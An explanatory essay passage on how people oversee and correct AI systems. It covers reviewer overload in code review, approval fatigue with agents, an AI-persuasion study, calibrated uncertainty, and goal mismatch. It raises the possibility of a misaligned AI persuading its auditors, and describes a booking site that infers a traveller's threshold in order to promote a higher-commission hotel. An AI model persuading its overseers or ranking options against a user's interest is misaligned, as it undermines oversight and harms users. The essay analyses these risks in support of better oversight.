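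A proposed code change is like a shortlist of one, which a colleague can accept, send back or reject. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

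For every 100 changes the company had produced before, it now produced about 310. Reviewers commented on roughly 65 of these, up from 39, but the number that went through without a human comment rose from about 61 to 245.

This did not visibly lower quality. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human comments may have prevented few serious faults. The study also can't separate the effects of newer models from those of growing use.

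Oversight may be more demanding with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask for approval along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this makes people worse at oversight. An agent's user has to follow its plans, tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than the user can read them. After many requests for approval, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the task, so they are less prepared to step in when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

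Mitchell and colleagues add that the effects of poor oversight could compound. Developers train models on human feedback, so a later model could learn from careless approvals that the approved behaviour was acceptable.

Their paper bases its argument on other people's studies, some of which rely on users' own accounts, and doesn't estimate how quickly oversight declines. They think the problem is partly fixable, and recommend interfaces that help users regain an understanding of what the agent is doing, regular rotation of reviewers, and work that keeps people using their skills.

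### An AI that argues for its choice

A reviewer who checks a ranking may ask the AI to justify it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to test how persuasive current models are. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person.

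The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers restricted it to messages of human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

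When an AI can produce 37 reasons for its top-ranked applicant, the recruiter has to verify more claims before she can confidently reject that applicant. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could persuade the people who audit it. Their experiments didn't test this, because participants had no duty to check anything and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them.

The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after a median of ten months. This fading may protect someone's long-term opinions, but it would come too late for a decision made the same afternoon.

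### How a more capable AI could make correction easier

The same abilities could also help users get what they want. A traveller who asks for "somewhere quiet near the conference" has left out her budget and whether she minds a bus ride. A simple recommender can only match her words, but a more capable one could infer some of what she left out from her past trips and ask about the rest. She could then correct its understanding of her goal before it ranks anything.

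The AI could also explain its choice in a way she can check quickly. If it tells her that the top hotel is $40 cheaper than the second but 20 minutes further away, she can fix the order with one sentence. In the earlier calculation, reducing the cost of a check from $2 to 50 cents would make checking worthwhile at error rates above 1% instead of 4%, so it would be worth checking an AI that is wrong 3% of the time.

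Inviting correction in doubtful cases could save even more. Suppose this AI makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 100 cases as uncertain, including 20 of the errors. Checking only the flagged cases costs $200 at the original price of $2 each, and the ten remaining errors cost $500. The total is $700, compared with $1,500 for checking nothing.

This depends on the AI detecting when it is likely to be wrong, but the confidence of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted their errors poorly. Those two models and GPT-4o, which was also tested in trials, were released before the second half of 2026, so newer models could give better warnings or more convincing wrong answers.

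### Accuracy and shared goals

Greater accuracy reduces the need for correction only if the AI becomes more accurate about what the user wants. Suppose an AI ranks options by its predictions of some goal, such as viewing time. Let *r* be the correlation between its scores and that goal, and *g* the correlation between that goal and the options' value to the user. If the AI's prediction errors are otherwise unrelated to that value, the correlation between its scores and the options' value to the user is *r* × *g*.

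The table applies this to the top-ranked of 100 options, again assuming normally distributed scores and values. It shows that option's expected value to the user, in standard deviations above or below the average option. The best option for the user would have an expected value of 2.51.

| Goal's correlation with the user's value (*g*) | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
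| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.13 | −1.25 |

When the AI shares the user's goal and predicts perfectly, the user has nothing to correct. When their goals only partly agree, greater accuracy still helps, but the user gets at most half of what she would gain from having the best option instead of an average one. When their goals conflict, a more accurate AI gives the user a worse result. A streaming service that claims to be 99% accurate may be predicting only what a viewer will watch, which can differ from what she will be glad she watched.

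An AI can also understand the user's goal without adopting it. Suppose a traveller will book any hotel worth at least 70 points to her, but will look elsewhere if the top result is worth less. A booking site that can't infer this limit may put a hotel worth 90 first to avoid losing her booking. If the site can infer the limit, it can instead promote whichever hotel worth at least 70 pays the highest commission. If that hotel is worth 71, she will book it without correcting the ranking, even if the site also lists one worth 100.
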